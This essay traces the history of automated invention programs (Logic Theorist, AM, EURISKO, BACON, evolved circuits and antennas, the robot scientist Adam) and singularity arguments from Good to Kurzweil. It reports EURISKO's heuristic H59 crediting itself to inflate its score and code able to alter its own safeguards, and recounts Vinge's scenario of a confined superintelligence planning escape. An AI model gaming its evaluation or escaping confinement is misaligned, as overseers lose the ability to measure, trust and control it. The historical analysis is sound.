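Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and the programmer Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to derive mathematics from logic. In principle, a program could prove any of these theorems by writing out every consequence of the axioms until the theorem turned up. Newell, Shaw and Simon called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys would eventually type every book in the museum. It has the same fault as the frame in Swift's Lagado, which produced every combination without selecting among them.

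The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. It first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that it could turn into the one it wanted by replacing some terms with others. Failing that, it looked for a known result of the form "A implies the theorem" and tried to prove A. To prove that A implies C, it could also take a known result that A implies B and try to prove that B implies C. These rules of thumb, or heuristics, can miss a proof that exists, but they shorten the search enormously. The program's selective search fit Ashby's argument, made the same year, that solving a problem is a matter of selection.

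The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*. It ran out of time or memory on most of the other 14. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* calls its proof of theorem 2.85 new and better. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the program's builders described this proof in a short article that listed the program as a co-author, and the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was evidently unwilling to publish a paper written partly by a machine. An editor might also have thought a neater proof of an elementary theorem was not much of a contribution, whoever had found it.

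Russell was more gracious when Simon told him about the program, replying that he wished he and Whitehead had known before they wasted ten years doing it by hand. But a program could not have saved them those years, which they had spent largely on choosing the axioms and deciding what was worth proving. The Logic Theorist was given both from their book. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years, which was far too optimistic.

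### AM and the discovery of numbers

Douglas Lenat wrote AM as a doctoral student at Stanford to find concepts worth studying rather than to prove theorems. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) describes giving the program 115 simple ideas from set theory, such as equality and the deletion of an element. Each idea had about two dozen slots for information such as examples, definitions and generalisations, and most of the slots were empty. He also wrote about 250 heuristics. Some added tasks to a list, such as finding examples of a concept, with reasons that together determined each task's priority. AM repeatedly carried out the task with the highest priority, which usually added new tasks to the list.

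The route to prime numbers shows how far this could go:

1. AM looked for examples of equal sets and found very few. A heuristic recommends weakening a condition that is almost never satisfied, and the weakened version of equality was "has the same length as".
2. AM then made a standard collection for each length, which is in effect a counting number.
3. Operations on collections became operations on numbers. AM arrived at multiplication in four separate ways, and the coincidence raised its rating.
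4. Another heuristic recommends looking at the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication is splitting a number into factors.
5. A further heuristic recommends looking at extreme cases. The numbers with the fewest divisors are the primes.

AM then conjectured that every number has only one factorisation into primes, and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture. AM could not prove anything, so both conjectures rested only on the examples it had tried.

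A good run took about an hour of computing and ended with about 300 concepts. Lenat estimated that 25 of the 185 new ones were winners, 100 were acceptable and 60 were a waste of time. When he made the program choose at random among the top twenty tasks, it still reached its main discoveries but took about three times as long. But when he removed the concept of equality, it never reached numbers.

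Mathematicians already knew everything on this list. AM's most original suggestion was to look at the opposite extreme from primes, numbers with unusually many divisors. Lenat developed that idea by hand, and the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied such numbers sixty years earlier. Lenat wrote that AM had found no new mathematics "purely on its own", and that its best ideas led to results only when a person took them over.

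AM's performance also got worse as it moved away from its starting point. Its heuristics were written for sets and gave poor guidance about numbers. Lenat described heuristics as "compiled hindsight", meaning rules that people make after working in a field and noticing what tends to work. AM began number theory without any such experience and could not turn what it found there into better heuristics.

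### The argument over why AM worked

In *AM* (1984), Ritchie and Hanna complained that Lenat's techniques remained obscure "in spite of the impressive performance". They treated Lenat's program as an example of a wider habit in artificial intelligence of building something large and impressive without stating clearly what theory it supports, which leaves other researchers nothing to build on. Lenat's thesis partly supports their criticism. In it, he acknowledged that many heuristics were combined into larger pieces of code, so nobody could easily measure what each contributed.

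Ken Haase, who partly rebuilt AM at MIT, gave a good example of what the obscurity could hide in *Discovery Systems* (1987), where he examined the heuristic that had produced numbers. The heuristic could recognise only a handful of simple changes to lists and could not work on its own output, so it was used only for that one discovery. It produced a class of lists in which every element was the letter T, and Lenat named the class "Numbers". AM did use these lists as numbers from then on, so the discovery was more than a label, but a reader who sees the word will naturally credit the program with more understanding than a list of Ts would suggest.

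Lenat replied in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), written with John Seely Brown of the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto. They shifted much of the credit from the heuristics to the programming language. AM stored each concept as a short program in Lisp, a language with close ties to mathematics, and made new concepts by altering those programs. The definition of a set of sets, for example, tests whether something is a set and whether each of its elements is a set. Replacing "set" with "list" in both places defines a list of lists, which is also a sensible idea. In a language well matched to its subject, a small blind change often produces something meaningful. But as AM's definitions grew from two lines to half a page, the same kind of change mostly produced nonsense.

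This answer makes AM's achievement look smaller, because the people who designed a language in which useful mathematical ideas are short had done much of the selection before the program started. In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) pointed out that Lenat had by then given three explanations of AM's success and failure, first in terms of heuristics, then representation, then a lack of general knowledge, and that nobody had tested any of them properly. Dietterich suspected that interesting concepts were so common near AM's starting point that almost any search would have found them. His evidence was a program by Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, which applied a few operators by brute force and reached addition, multiplication, square roots and logarithms.

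### EURISKO, which revised its own rules

AM may have stalled because it could not write new heuristics. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes six years of work on a program that could. EURISKO stored heuristics in the same form as any other concept, so a heuristic could examine, alter or replace other heuristics, including those that produced new heuristics. In 1959, Good had called improving one's own method of learning "type II" learning. EURISKO was an early working attempt at this, and so at recursive self-improvement, which makes it the most important of these programs for the history of Good's idea.

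At first almost every altered heuristic was useless or harmful. Each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of Lisp, a condition and an action, some more than a page long. Lenat gradually broke the blocks into dozens of small, specialised slots. The average piece of code shrank from sixty lines to three, and blind changes began to produce sensible heuristics again. EURISKO eventually helped define new slots, but Lenat did most of the long redesign that made it work.

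EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Each ship has about fifty parameters with about ten possible values each, which allows some 10⁵⁰ designs. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game and gave the program a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old version and the new, and tried to express the difference as a design rule to guide later changes. It used 1,300 hours of computing, and the journalist George Johnson puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000.

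EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. In the first exchange of fire in a typical battle, it lost fifteen ships and the enemy lost five of its twenty. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed ship that nothing could hit. The idea came from a simulation in which a lifeboat, the only ship left on its side, survived round after round. With this ship, a losing player could withdraw and repair the rest of the fleet, then start the battle again. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the 1981 final, the opponent surrendered before either side fired a shot.

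EURISKO won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody involved with it had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules to remove the oddities it had exploited, but it won again in 1982 with a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. A rule it had derived the year before, that the best choice is usually nearly but not quite extreme, helped it find the new design. What it had learned about designing fleets therefore made its next round of design quicker, as recursive self-improvement requires.

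Lenat took 60 percent of the credit for the first win and gave EURISKO 40 percent. Every twelve hours or so he had gone through the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. In one example he gave of what the program had found, a hit on the crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. No navy could use this, but the task was to win the game. As in Wiener's bottle factory, the program met the stated goal in a way that the people who wrote the rules had not intended.

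### Why EURISKO stalled

The clearest case of a heuristic about heuristics came when EURISKO generalised a successful rule, called H12, by changing "and" to "or" in its condition. The new version's condition was met much more often, but the rule was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it and created several rules that would have prevented the mistake. It then kept records of how they performed. Two of them became permanent. One banned replacing "and" with "or" in the condition of a heuristic, and the other was a modified version of a broader ban on generalising such conditions. This was real learning about how to learn, but it only kept the program from repeating one kind of error.

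Other changes that EURISKO made to itself went worse. Soon after it began to create heuristics, one of them, H59, reached a value of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat was excited until he saw that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard he wrote, so he eventually set aside a small part that they could not change. Another new heuristic was that all heuristics made by the machine were terrible and should be eliminated, but by luck it was among the first that EURISKO eliminated.

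H59 shows a difficulty that Good had not considered. A system that improves itself needs a test of whether a change is an improvement. If the system can alter the test, raising its score may be easier than getting better, but if it can't, the test stays as good or as bad as its human designer made it. Lenat prevented EURISKO from altering the test, which was surely right but meant that EURISKO could not improve all of itself.

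EURISKO could not improve its control code either. Lenat had stored the main loop in a form that the program could edit, and he reports that its edits "always resulted in bugs". It did occasionally speed up other parts of its code by replacing a slower test with a faster one, though most of these substitutions were errors. In mathematics, 500 hours of running produced 200 concepts that Lenat agreed were interesting and 11 valuable heuristics. None was a powerful new heuristic for set theory or number theory. An explosion would have required each new heuristic to make the next ones easier to find, and there is no sign that this happened.

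Lenat changed his explanation again. In 1987 he and Edward Feigenbaum argued that general methods are not enough, because a search needs a great deal of knowledge to constrain it. By then he had begun Cyc, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer, largely by hand. This was a considerable retreat from his earlier hope that a program would discover what it needed.

For decades nobody could check Lenat's account, because he did not release EURISKO's code and later said he had not kept a copy. In November 2023 a programmer known as White_Flame found the source code for both AM and EURISKO in a Stanford archive (White_Flame, 2023, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*). The files had been password-protected until Lenat died earlier that year. Another user has since run EURISKO with almost no changes, but running it is only the first step towards repeating its results.

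### BACON and the laws in the tables

EURISKO did best when something outside its heuristics, such as a simulated battle, determined which idea was better. BACON, which Pat Langley began in the late 1970s and developed with Simon and others, tested formulas against measurements, looking for one that gave the same value in every row of a table. If two quantities rose together, its main heuristics had it compute their ratio. If one rose as the other fell, it computed their product, and if a quantity was constant, it reported a law.

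Kepler's third law relates a planet's distance from the Sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit the Sun (P). The procedure for this law runs as follows, with modern figures in units of the Earth's distance and year.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

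A planet's distance from the sun, D, and its orbital period, P, rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies them and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet. The same heuristics recovered Boyle's law for gases and Galileo's law of falling bodies. Later versions could handle several variables and introduce a hidden property to account for differences between objects, such as electrical resistance in Ohm's law.

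Kepler took years to find this law, but he also had to work out which quantities to compare. BACON's builders gave it only the two relevant columns of data. Yulin Qin and Simon tested how much that helps by giving Kepler's figures to fourteen people without telling them what the numbers represented. They reported in 1990 that four of them found the law. The result supports Simon's view that finding such a formula takes no special genius. It also suggests that a good part of Kepler's discovery was working out which quantities to compare.

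### Breeding circuits and antennas

Finding laws is discovery rather than invention, since nobody has to build anything. John Koza, a computer scientist at Stanford, applied genetic programming to the design of things people could patent. The method is close to what Alfred Marshall had imagined in about 1867, machines that improve because the better ones leave more copies. For an electrical circuit it works like this:

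1. People specify what the circuit should do. In one problem it was to pass signals below 1,000 cycles a second and block those above 2,000.
2. The computer starts from a trivial circuit, little more than a wire between a source and a load, and generates many thousands of random recipes for growing it. A recipe is a branching set of instructions, such as turning a wire into a capacitor or splitting it into two parallel wires.
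3. It carries out each recipe, simulates the resulting circuit at 101 frequencies, and scores how far the output is from the specification.
4. It copies the better recipes more often than the worse ones. Some copies it alters at random, and others it pairs up so that they exchange branches.
5. It repeats the scoring and copying for dozens of generations.

The early circuits hardly worked, but one run of the filter problem ended with a ladder of coils and capacitors in the layout that George Campbell of the American telephone company AT&T had patented in 1917. By 2003 Koza and his colleagues had counted 21 patented inventions whose design or function genetic programming had duplicated, six of them patented since the start of 2000. Patents are a sensible measure because an independent examiner had already decided that each invention was not obvious to a skilled engineer.

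The method searches well because half of a good recipe is often useful in another one. Ashby's thief could open a lock with a thousand dials if each dial clicked, and exchanging branches similarly works because parts of a circuit can be good separately. The builders supplied the specification, the list of components and a simulator based on a century of electrical theory, but not the layout, which is what Campbell's patent protects. Two other results are more significant, because with a rediscovery people know beforehand that the problem has a solution. These were designs for industrial controllers that outperformed the standard ones, and the US Patent Office granted a patent on them in 2005. The patent named Koza and two colleagues as the inventors, a convention that Stephen Thaler later challenged in court on behalf of his own machine.

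A group at NASA's Ames Research Center used a similar method to design an antenna for Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched in March 2006. Its program evolved instructions for bending wire and scored each resulting shape in a simulation of radio waves. The final antenna looks like a bent paper clip, and an engineer would probably not have drawn it. Each satellite carried two antennas. In tests on a model of the spacecraft, a pair of the evolved antennas was 93 per cent efficient, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of a contractor's conventional design. The evolved design took about three person-months to reach a prototype, and the conventional one took five.

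When NASA changed the satellites' planned orbit, the antenna no longer met the requirements. The group revised its scoring and had a new antenna built and ready to test in about four weeks. This was a practical advantage over a human designer, who might have had to start again. People still noticed that the requirement had changed, wrote the new score, bent the wire and took the measurements.

### A robot that ran its own experiments

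Adam, which Ross King and colleagues at Aberystwyth and Cambridge described in *Science* in 2009, also took over some of the laboratory work. It investigated the "orphan" enzymes of baker's yeast. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and an orphan is one that the yeast evidently has, because the reaction takes place, but whose gene nobody has identified.

Adam had a model of yeast chemistry written in logic. To find a yeast gene that might make a particular enzyme, it looked for a gene that makes that enzyme in another organism, then searched the yeast genome for a similar sequence. If the candidate was right, a strain of yeast without that gene should grow differently when certain chemicals were added to its food. Adam worked out which strains and chemicals would test this, and its robotic equipment took the strains from a freezer, grew them, measured their growth and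 passed the results back for analysis. It could start more than a thousand experiments a day, while a technician brought supplies and removed waste.

Adam tested twenty hypotheses about thirteen orphan enzymes, and its measurements supported twelve of them. King's group checked one enzyme by hand and confirmed that three genes Adam had identified could make it. They also found that the literature already held strong evidence for six of the twenty hypotheses, but the database they had given Adam did not include it. This weakens the claim to novelty but supports the method, since Adam had reached the same conclusions as other scientists independently.

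King and his colleagues raised Lovelace's objection themselves, acknowledging that one could argue the answers were already implicit in what they had given Adam. They also granted that the knowledge it had found was modest. But reasoning from the database could not have established which genes were responsible, and nobody knew until the experiments were done. Adam is therefore a better answer to Lovelace than AM was, because some of what Adam learned came from experiments on yeast, whereas AM found consequences of definitions it already had.

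### How many of the conditions they met

Together, these programs largely meet the first of the five conditions, that inventing is work a machine can do. Among them, they chose problems, proposed and tested designs, and selected among the designs, and a few of the results were new to everyone. No single program did all of this. AM came closest to finding a problem on its own, but nobody needed the ideas it worked on. The antenna program produced a design that NASA needed, but only after people had specified exactly what the antenna had to do.

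These programs were far from meeting the second condition, that a machine surpasses people at all inventing and at machine design in particular. Each worked in a small area that its builders had prepared, and an engineer using genetic programming was a better inventor than either the engineer or the program alone. As well as fleets, EURISKO produced promising components for three-dimensional chips, and Koza's method designed circuits, so machines were designing parts of machines. Apart from EURISKO's small repairs to itself, none of the programs designed a better version of itself. AI systems of the 2020s have gone far beyond these programs, so the limits of the earlier programs don't show what machines can do now.

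Adam met the third condition, on testing and building, but only for one kind of experiment. Most of the other programs relied on simulators, which are only as accurate as the theory they are built on. Lenat pointed out that a program experimenting in a simulator built on Newton's laws may rediscover those laws but will never discover Einstein's theories.

The question of whether a machine would keep serving human ends hardly arose, because these programs could do only what their builders let them do. H59 was harmless only for that reason. It still scored well in a way that defeated the purpose of the score, even though it had no wishes and Lenat could inspect the program line by line.

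On the fifth condition, the people who came closest to being made obsolete were EURISKO's opponents at the Traveller tournament. After they lost, the organisers rewrote the rules. The players came back the next year with their own fleets, jeered at EURISKO's unarmoured ships, and lost again.

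## From Good's sentence to the singularity, 1964 to 2005

People were repeating Good's phrase before he published it in 1965. On 16 September 1964 Howard Campaigne of the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, gave a talk on thinking machines to a military electronics conference. Campaigne (1964), in *Time Is*, supposed that adaptive behaviour amounts to learning and that learning has no limit. If so, he said, crediting Good, this would be "the last invention man will ever have to make". Campaigne's bibliography, which Ptak reproduces, lists a paper by Good on an "Ultra-Intelligent Machine" dated May 1963, so the idea was evidently circulating in draft.

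Good had required his machine to be docile. Campaigne dropped that condition and required unlimited learning, which he defended only by asking "why should it be limited?" Learning could be limited because the learner lacks something it cannot learn. The checkers program that Wiener admired, for example, could reweigh the factors on its list but could not add new ones. Campaigne himself knew of no respectable demonstration of induction, one of five operations that Marvin Minsky of MIT thought any thinking machine must perform, though he knew of such demonstrations for search, pattern recognition, learning and planning. He said induction was also called "jumping to conclusions", and Campbell's machines of 1932 had needed a person to do it.

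Campaigne wanted somebody to build a thinking machine anyway, as "a matter of self-respect", just as people had to climb Everest. But he called it "fatuous" to forecast that the chess champion would soon be a machine, because nobody enters a bicycle in an Olympic footrace. He expected chess players to ban machines once the machines played well enough. On this view, people can keep doing something that machines do better if they care who does it, but few drivers care who invented their windshield wipers.

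Two weeks later Burck (1964) discussed the subject in *Will the computer outwit man?*, an article in the American business magazine *Fortune*. He did not mention Good, but one of the fears he described was that creative computers would push most people into a "humiliating and intolerably inferior role". To counter it he relied mainly on Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program. Samuel expected programs that would give one machine instructions for designing and building a more powerful one. But he thought people would stay on top as the originators, because they would have to show the machine how to do this and would need to understand more than it did.

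Samuel's own program weakens his argument, because it had learned to play better than he could. He needed to understand learning, but he did not have to understand more each time the program's play improved. If people could show a machine how to get better at designing machines, they might not need to understand the designs that followed. Nobody knew how to do that in 1964, and Lenat's later trouble with EURISKO suggests how hard it was.

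Samuel allowed for one exception, an artificial brain complex enough to act independently. He thought it about as likely as every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck estimated that such a brain would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at five cents for each cell and one cent for each connection. The other figures in Burck's article do not support this. Ten billion cells with a hundred connections each would cost about $10.5 billion. Even with ten thousand connections each, the cost would be about a trillion dollars, a millionth of what *Fortune* printed. A better objection, from Samuel, was that nobody knew how the brain's connections were arranged.

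### Lem and the shortage of scientists

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem reached the idea of automatic invention in the same year by a different route, starting from the view that science would run out of people. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964), he noted that the number of scientific journals had doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century and that the number of scientists was also growing exponentially. If this continued, everyone on Earth would be a scientist in about fifty years. Well before that, he thought, science would meet an "information barrier", which he also called the "megabyte bomb". He expected this growth to begin slowing within thirty to seventy years.

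Lem also thought that each new discovery required more scientists than the last. By his figures, the number of scientists doubled every ten years and the number of discoveries every thirty. Over thirty years there would be eight times as many scientists but only twice as many discoveries, so the number of discoveries per scientist would fall to a quarter of what it had been.

Once there were too few scientists to study everything, someone would have to choose what to leave out. Lem compared science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes, where a group that bought only half the tickets might win nothing. The example is poor because half the tickets, bought at random, would almost certainly include close to 500 winners. But discoveries, unlike cash prizes, are not interchangeable, and nobody can tell in advance which abandoned field holds the one that matters. Lem thought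 useful technology had nearly always come from research with no practical aim, which makes the choice harder.

An obvious remedy for a shortage of scientists is to build artificial ones. Lem thought this would only defer the crisis, since their number could not grow for ever either. His objection is correct but not very damaging, because if engineers could copy a machine scientist, they might defer the crisis for a very long time.

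Lem preferred what he called "information farming". A device would collect facts, form a generalisation, test it against new facts, and give human experts only the successful theories. He didn't want an "electronic superman", because he thought brains handle too few variables at once when they reason. His model was the fertilised egg, which develops into an organism without anyone having to write out the quadrillions of formulas that would describe its chemistry. Bits of information, perhaps encoded in molecules in a container, might similarly mutate, cross-breed and grow into a theory. The user could take the theory without asking how it was made, as a gardener picks apples.

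This was speculation, as Lem himself said, and like the frame in Swift's Lagado, it needs some way to pick out the good results. In evolution, the environment does that. A farm for theories would need either experiments, with their expense and delays, or, where people know enough to build one, a good enough simulation, such as Koza later had for his circuits.

Lem accepted that nobody might understand how such a machine worked. He proposed treating Ashby's intelligence amplifier as a "black box". A person who jumps over a ditch solves a hard problem in mechanics without being able to write down the equations, and the amplifier could solve problems in the same way. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, credits him with anticipating deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Lem did prefer machines that develop to machines that follow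 written rules, and he saw promise in Rosenblatt's perceptrons. However, he also seriously considered colloids and single-celled animals that had swallowed powdered iron. He also had blind mutation in mind, whereas engineers train today's networks by calculated adjustments.

The book had little chance to influence the American writers who came next, because the University of Minnesota Press did not publish a full English translation until 2013. Nautilus' *The Book No One Read* calls it the source of the rest of Lem's work.

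Julius Lukasiewicz named a related problem in the title of his *Leonardo* paper, *The Ignorance Explosion* (Lukasiewicz, 1974). If knowledge doubles every fifteen years, as Lem's journals did, and a person keeps reading at the same speed, the share she can read falls to an eighth of what it was over a working life of forty-five years. Machines that invent would make this worse, because they would add to knowledge without giving anyone more time to read. Lukasiewicz reused the title for a book on industrial civilisation, *Ignorance Explosion* (Lukasiewicz, 1994). In its description of the book, the publisher refers to an "increasingly complex, artificial and dehumanized technological environment".

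### Solomonoff's equations

Good had written that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines designed machines, but he had not calculated anything. The American theorist Ray Solomonoff did the calculation twenty years later. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that somebody had built a machine with about the problem-solving ability of a human scientist, and that people then bought more such machines and set them to work on computer science. He used three quantities:

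- c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together. It starts at 1.
- x is the computing power that a dollar buys. It also starts at 1.
- R is the rate of spending on machine scientists. At R = 1 and starting prices, a year's spending buys as much capacity as the whole human community has.

Two equations connect them:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

According to the first, the community grows faster as computers get cheaper. According to the second, the yearly percentage improvement in computers is proportional to the number of researchers, whether human or artificial. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community of constant size would double the power per dollar every four years, roughly what he took the rate to be in 1985. Combining the two gives

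dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The right-hand side has c squared, rather than the c of ordinary exponential growth, because additional researchers also make the next ones cheaper. For any positive R, the community becomes infinitely large in a finite time: less than five years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and about 21 if R is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

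Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to one brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand brains, his figure for the community, would have cost $100 billion. Falling prices would bring this down to $100 million by 2025. If people then spent $10 million a year, R would be 0.1 and the infinity would arrive in about 2036. If the machines did nothing to improve computers, the same spending over those 11 years would make the community only about four times as large.

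In a simpler series, the first doubling of ability takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into eight years. Solomonoff's research community grows in this way near the end of its run.

| Doubling | Time it takes | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 years | 4 years |
| 2nd | 2 years | 6 years |
| 3rd | 1 year | 7 years |
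| 4th | 6 months | 7½ years |
| 10th | about 3 days | 8 years, less 3 days |
| 20th | about 4 minutes | 8 years, less 4 minutes |

If the first doubling takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into eight years, because the sum 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … never passes 8. If each took nine tenths as long as the one before, the total would be forty years. If they all took the same time, growth would be exponential and there would be no final date.

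The infinity comes from the second equation, which assumes that a researcher improves computers by the same percentage each year however good they already are. If each further percentage gain became harder in proportion to the power per dollar already reached, the equations would produce ordinary exponential growth instead, and later economists built models on assumptions of that kind. Solomonoff himself wrote that an infinity usually means the equations have stopped being valid. He added that computing had become cheaper for so long only because engineers kept finding radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

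The model also leaves out the time it takes to build things. In the table, the twentieth doubling requires somebody to design, manufacture and install better computers in four minutes. If no doubling can take less than a month, the series runs as before for six doublings, or nearly eight years, and then ability doubles every month. Ability never becomes infinite, but it grows about four-thousandfold each year, which most people would still call an explosion.

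Solomonoff claimed much less than his equations implied. He thought the research community would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aircraft, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year, though a person might need years to appreciate any one of them. He added in an afterthought that a large machine should do even better than its size suggested, because its parts could share ideas in full detail, whereas scientists have to talk to each other.

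His equations begin only after somebody has built the first machine scientist. Building one depended on a general theory of problem solving, which he expected in one to fifty years. He noted that Newell and Simon had failed to get one of their programs to improve its own methods, and he knew of Lenat's trouble with EURISKO.

### The word "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving a finite value. The fraction 1/x has one at zero, and Solomonoff's community has one 11 years after its start, though he did not use the word. Von Neumann apparently used it in a conversation with his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, about the ever-faster progress of technology. Ulam recalled in a 1958 tribute to the late von Neumann that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could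 not continue in their familiar form.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted Ulam's recollection at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *Technological Singularity*, he observed that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of normal progress, whereas Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without such intelligence, he thought, people would merely have more technical riches than they could absorb. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

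Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point at which "our old models must be discarded", which doesn't require anything to become infinite. He had noticed the problem as a science fiction writer. Writers in the genre used to set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but when they now extrapolated carefully, they reached something they could not imagine only a few decades away. An author who cannot write a plausible character much cleverer than himself has a real difficulty, but it is weaker as evidence about the world, since people also fail to foresee quite ordinary changes.

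He also gave a reason for expecting a break. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world. People can try things out in their heads, which is thousands of times faster. A machine that ran such trials faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals. This argument holds only where the mental model is good enough. Where it isn't, as with the spring in Mary Anderson's wiper, both people and the machine would have to test things in the world.

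Vinge quoted Good's paragraph, including the proviso, and then rejected it. An ultraintelligent machine would not be humankind's tool, he wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins, or chimpanzees". The comparison has the same flaw as Wright's horses in 1929, because rabbits did not design humans or choose what humans would want. Vinge's argument about confinement is better. Eric Drexler, who wrote about nanotechnology, had proposed locking such machines up and examining their results before using them. Vinge asked readers to imagine being the prisoner, with masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could then spend ten years planning an escape in about five minutes of the masters' time.

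He thought that building rules into the machine would not help either, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than a machine without them. Competition would then favour the dangerous kind, and a government that banned the research would only ensure that somebody else built such a machine first. Garrett had said much the same of engines in 1926. The premise about rules is doubtful, since a reliable machine may be worth more to its owner than a cleverer one that might turn on him. But the argument still holds if a few owners prefer the cleverer machine.

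If Vinge was right, Good's claim fails on the fourth of the five conditions, that the machine keeps serving human ends. People would have made the last invention they controlled, but they would still need many more.

Vinge described how he might be wrong. In this scenario, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody had automated the design work needed for further improvement, and human designers were not good enough to do it themselves. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". The result would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

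### Moravec, Kurzweil and the curves

Vinge's dates rested largely on the growth of computing power, and so did those of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated how much computation the retina does by comparing it with computer vision programs, then scaled up to the whole brain and got ten trillion calculations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030.

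Vinge reports that most participants in a 1992 workshop agreed with Moravec that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another minority suspected that single nerve cells do far more than people suppose, in which case computers could be short by a factor of ten billion. If power kept doubling every two years, the first gap would close in about twenty years and the second in about sixty-six. Hardware as fast as the brain would also need the right software. Vinge expected many false starts in developing it, so he thought machines would match human thinking only after their hardware was well beyond the brain's power.

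The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from curves of technological growth in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He held that technology as a whole grows exponentially, that the rate of growth also rises, and that the singularity would come in 2045. In 2000 he told an audience that it had taken ninety years to get the first million instructions per second for a thousand dollars, and that the industry now added as much every day. A constant rate of growth could produce the same result, so the comparison does not show that the rate was rising. When a thousand dollars already buys a thousand million instructions per second, an increase of 40 per cent a year adds more than a million a day.

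A plain exponential has no singularity, meaning no point at which it becomes infinite. If something doubles every year, the coming year always looks enormous beside everything before it, whichever year one picks. Kurzweil's faster curve has no infinite point either, so he chose a threshold for his date, the year when he expected new machine intelligence to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence of his own day. Solomonoff's date follows from the equations, but it depends on an assumption that he did not fully trust.

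Such extrapolation had critics well before Kurzweil. The physicist John Platt (1965) wrote that many measures of technical achievement had risen like the number of bacteria in a colony, but that a colony's growth slows as it uses up its food, so the exponential bends into an S-shaped curve. Lem had made the same comparison the year before. The two curves look alike at first, which makes forecasting difficult. A quantity that starts at 1 and at first doubles every year, but has a ceiling of 1,000, reaches about 31 after five years, when a true exponential would reach 32. After ten years it reaches about 506, and the exponential 1,024. After fifteen it is at about 970, with almost no growth left, while the exponential has passed 32,000.

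Kurzweil answered that each technology does follow an S-curve, but a new one takes over when the old one levels off, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. This has happened several times, which is some reason to expect it again, though Solomonoff called that same reasoning faith. Theodore Modis, a physicist whose list of historical milestones Kurzweil used, thought that the milestones fitted an S-curve just as well and that the fastest change might already be past. Such lists have another weakness, because people remember recent events better and find more of them worth listing. The encyclopedia article *Accelerating change* describes a position between the two, in which progress stops accelerating but continues at the "possibly huge" speed it has reached.

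None of these critics had shown where the ceiling is. If progress follows an S-curve that flattens far above human ability, growth will be finite, but machines will still be better inventors than people. Good's claim therefore depends on the height of the ceiling, which nobody can determine from the early part of the curve.

### What would be left for people

Lem left the choice of goals to people. His knowledge machines would be like telescopes, showing only what the civilisation that owned them chose to look at. He saw no sense in building artificial people and dismissed the idea of a machine revolt as an old myth about devils. Nine years later he was less certain that a superior mind would keep to the goals people set for it. As Brown relates, the machine in Lem's story "Golem XIV" (1973) tells the military experts around it that it has no interest in their doctrine or in applied science.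 It has only curiosity in common with people, and although it harms nobody, it is no use to anyone who wants something invented.

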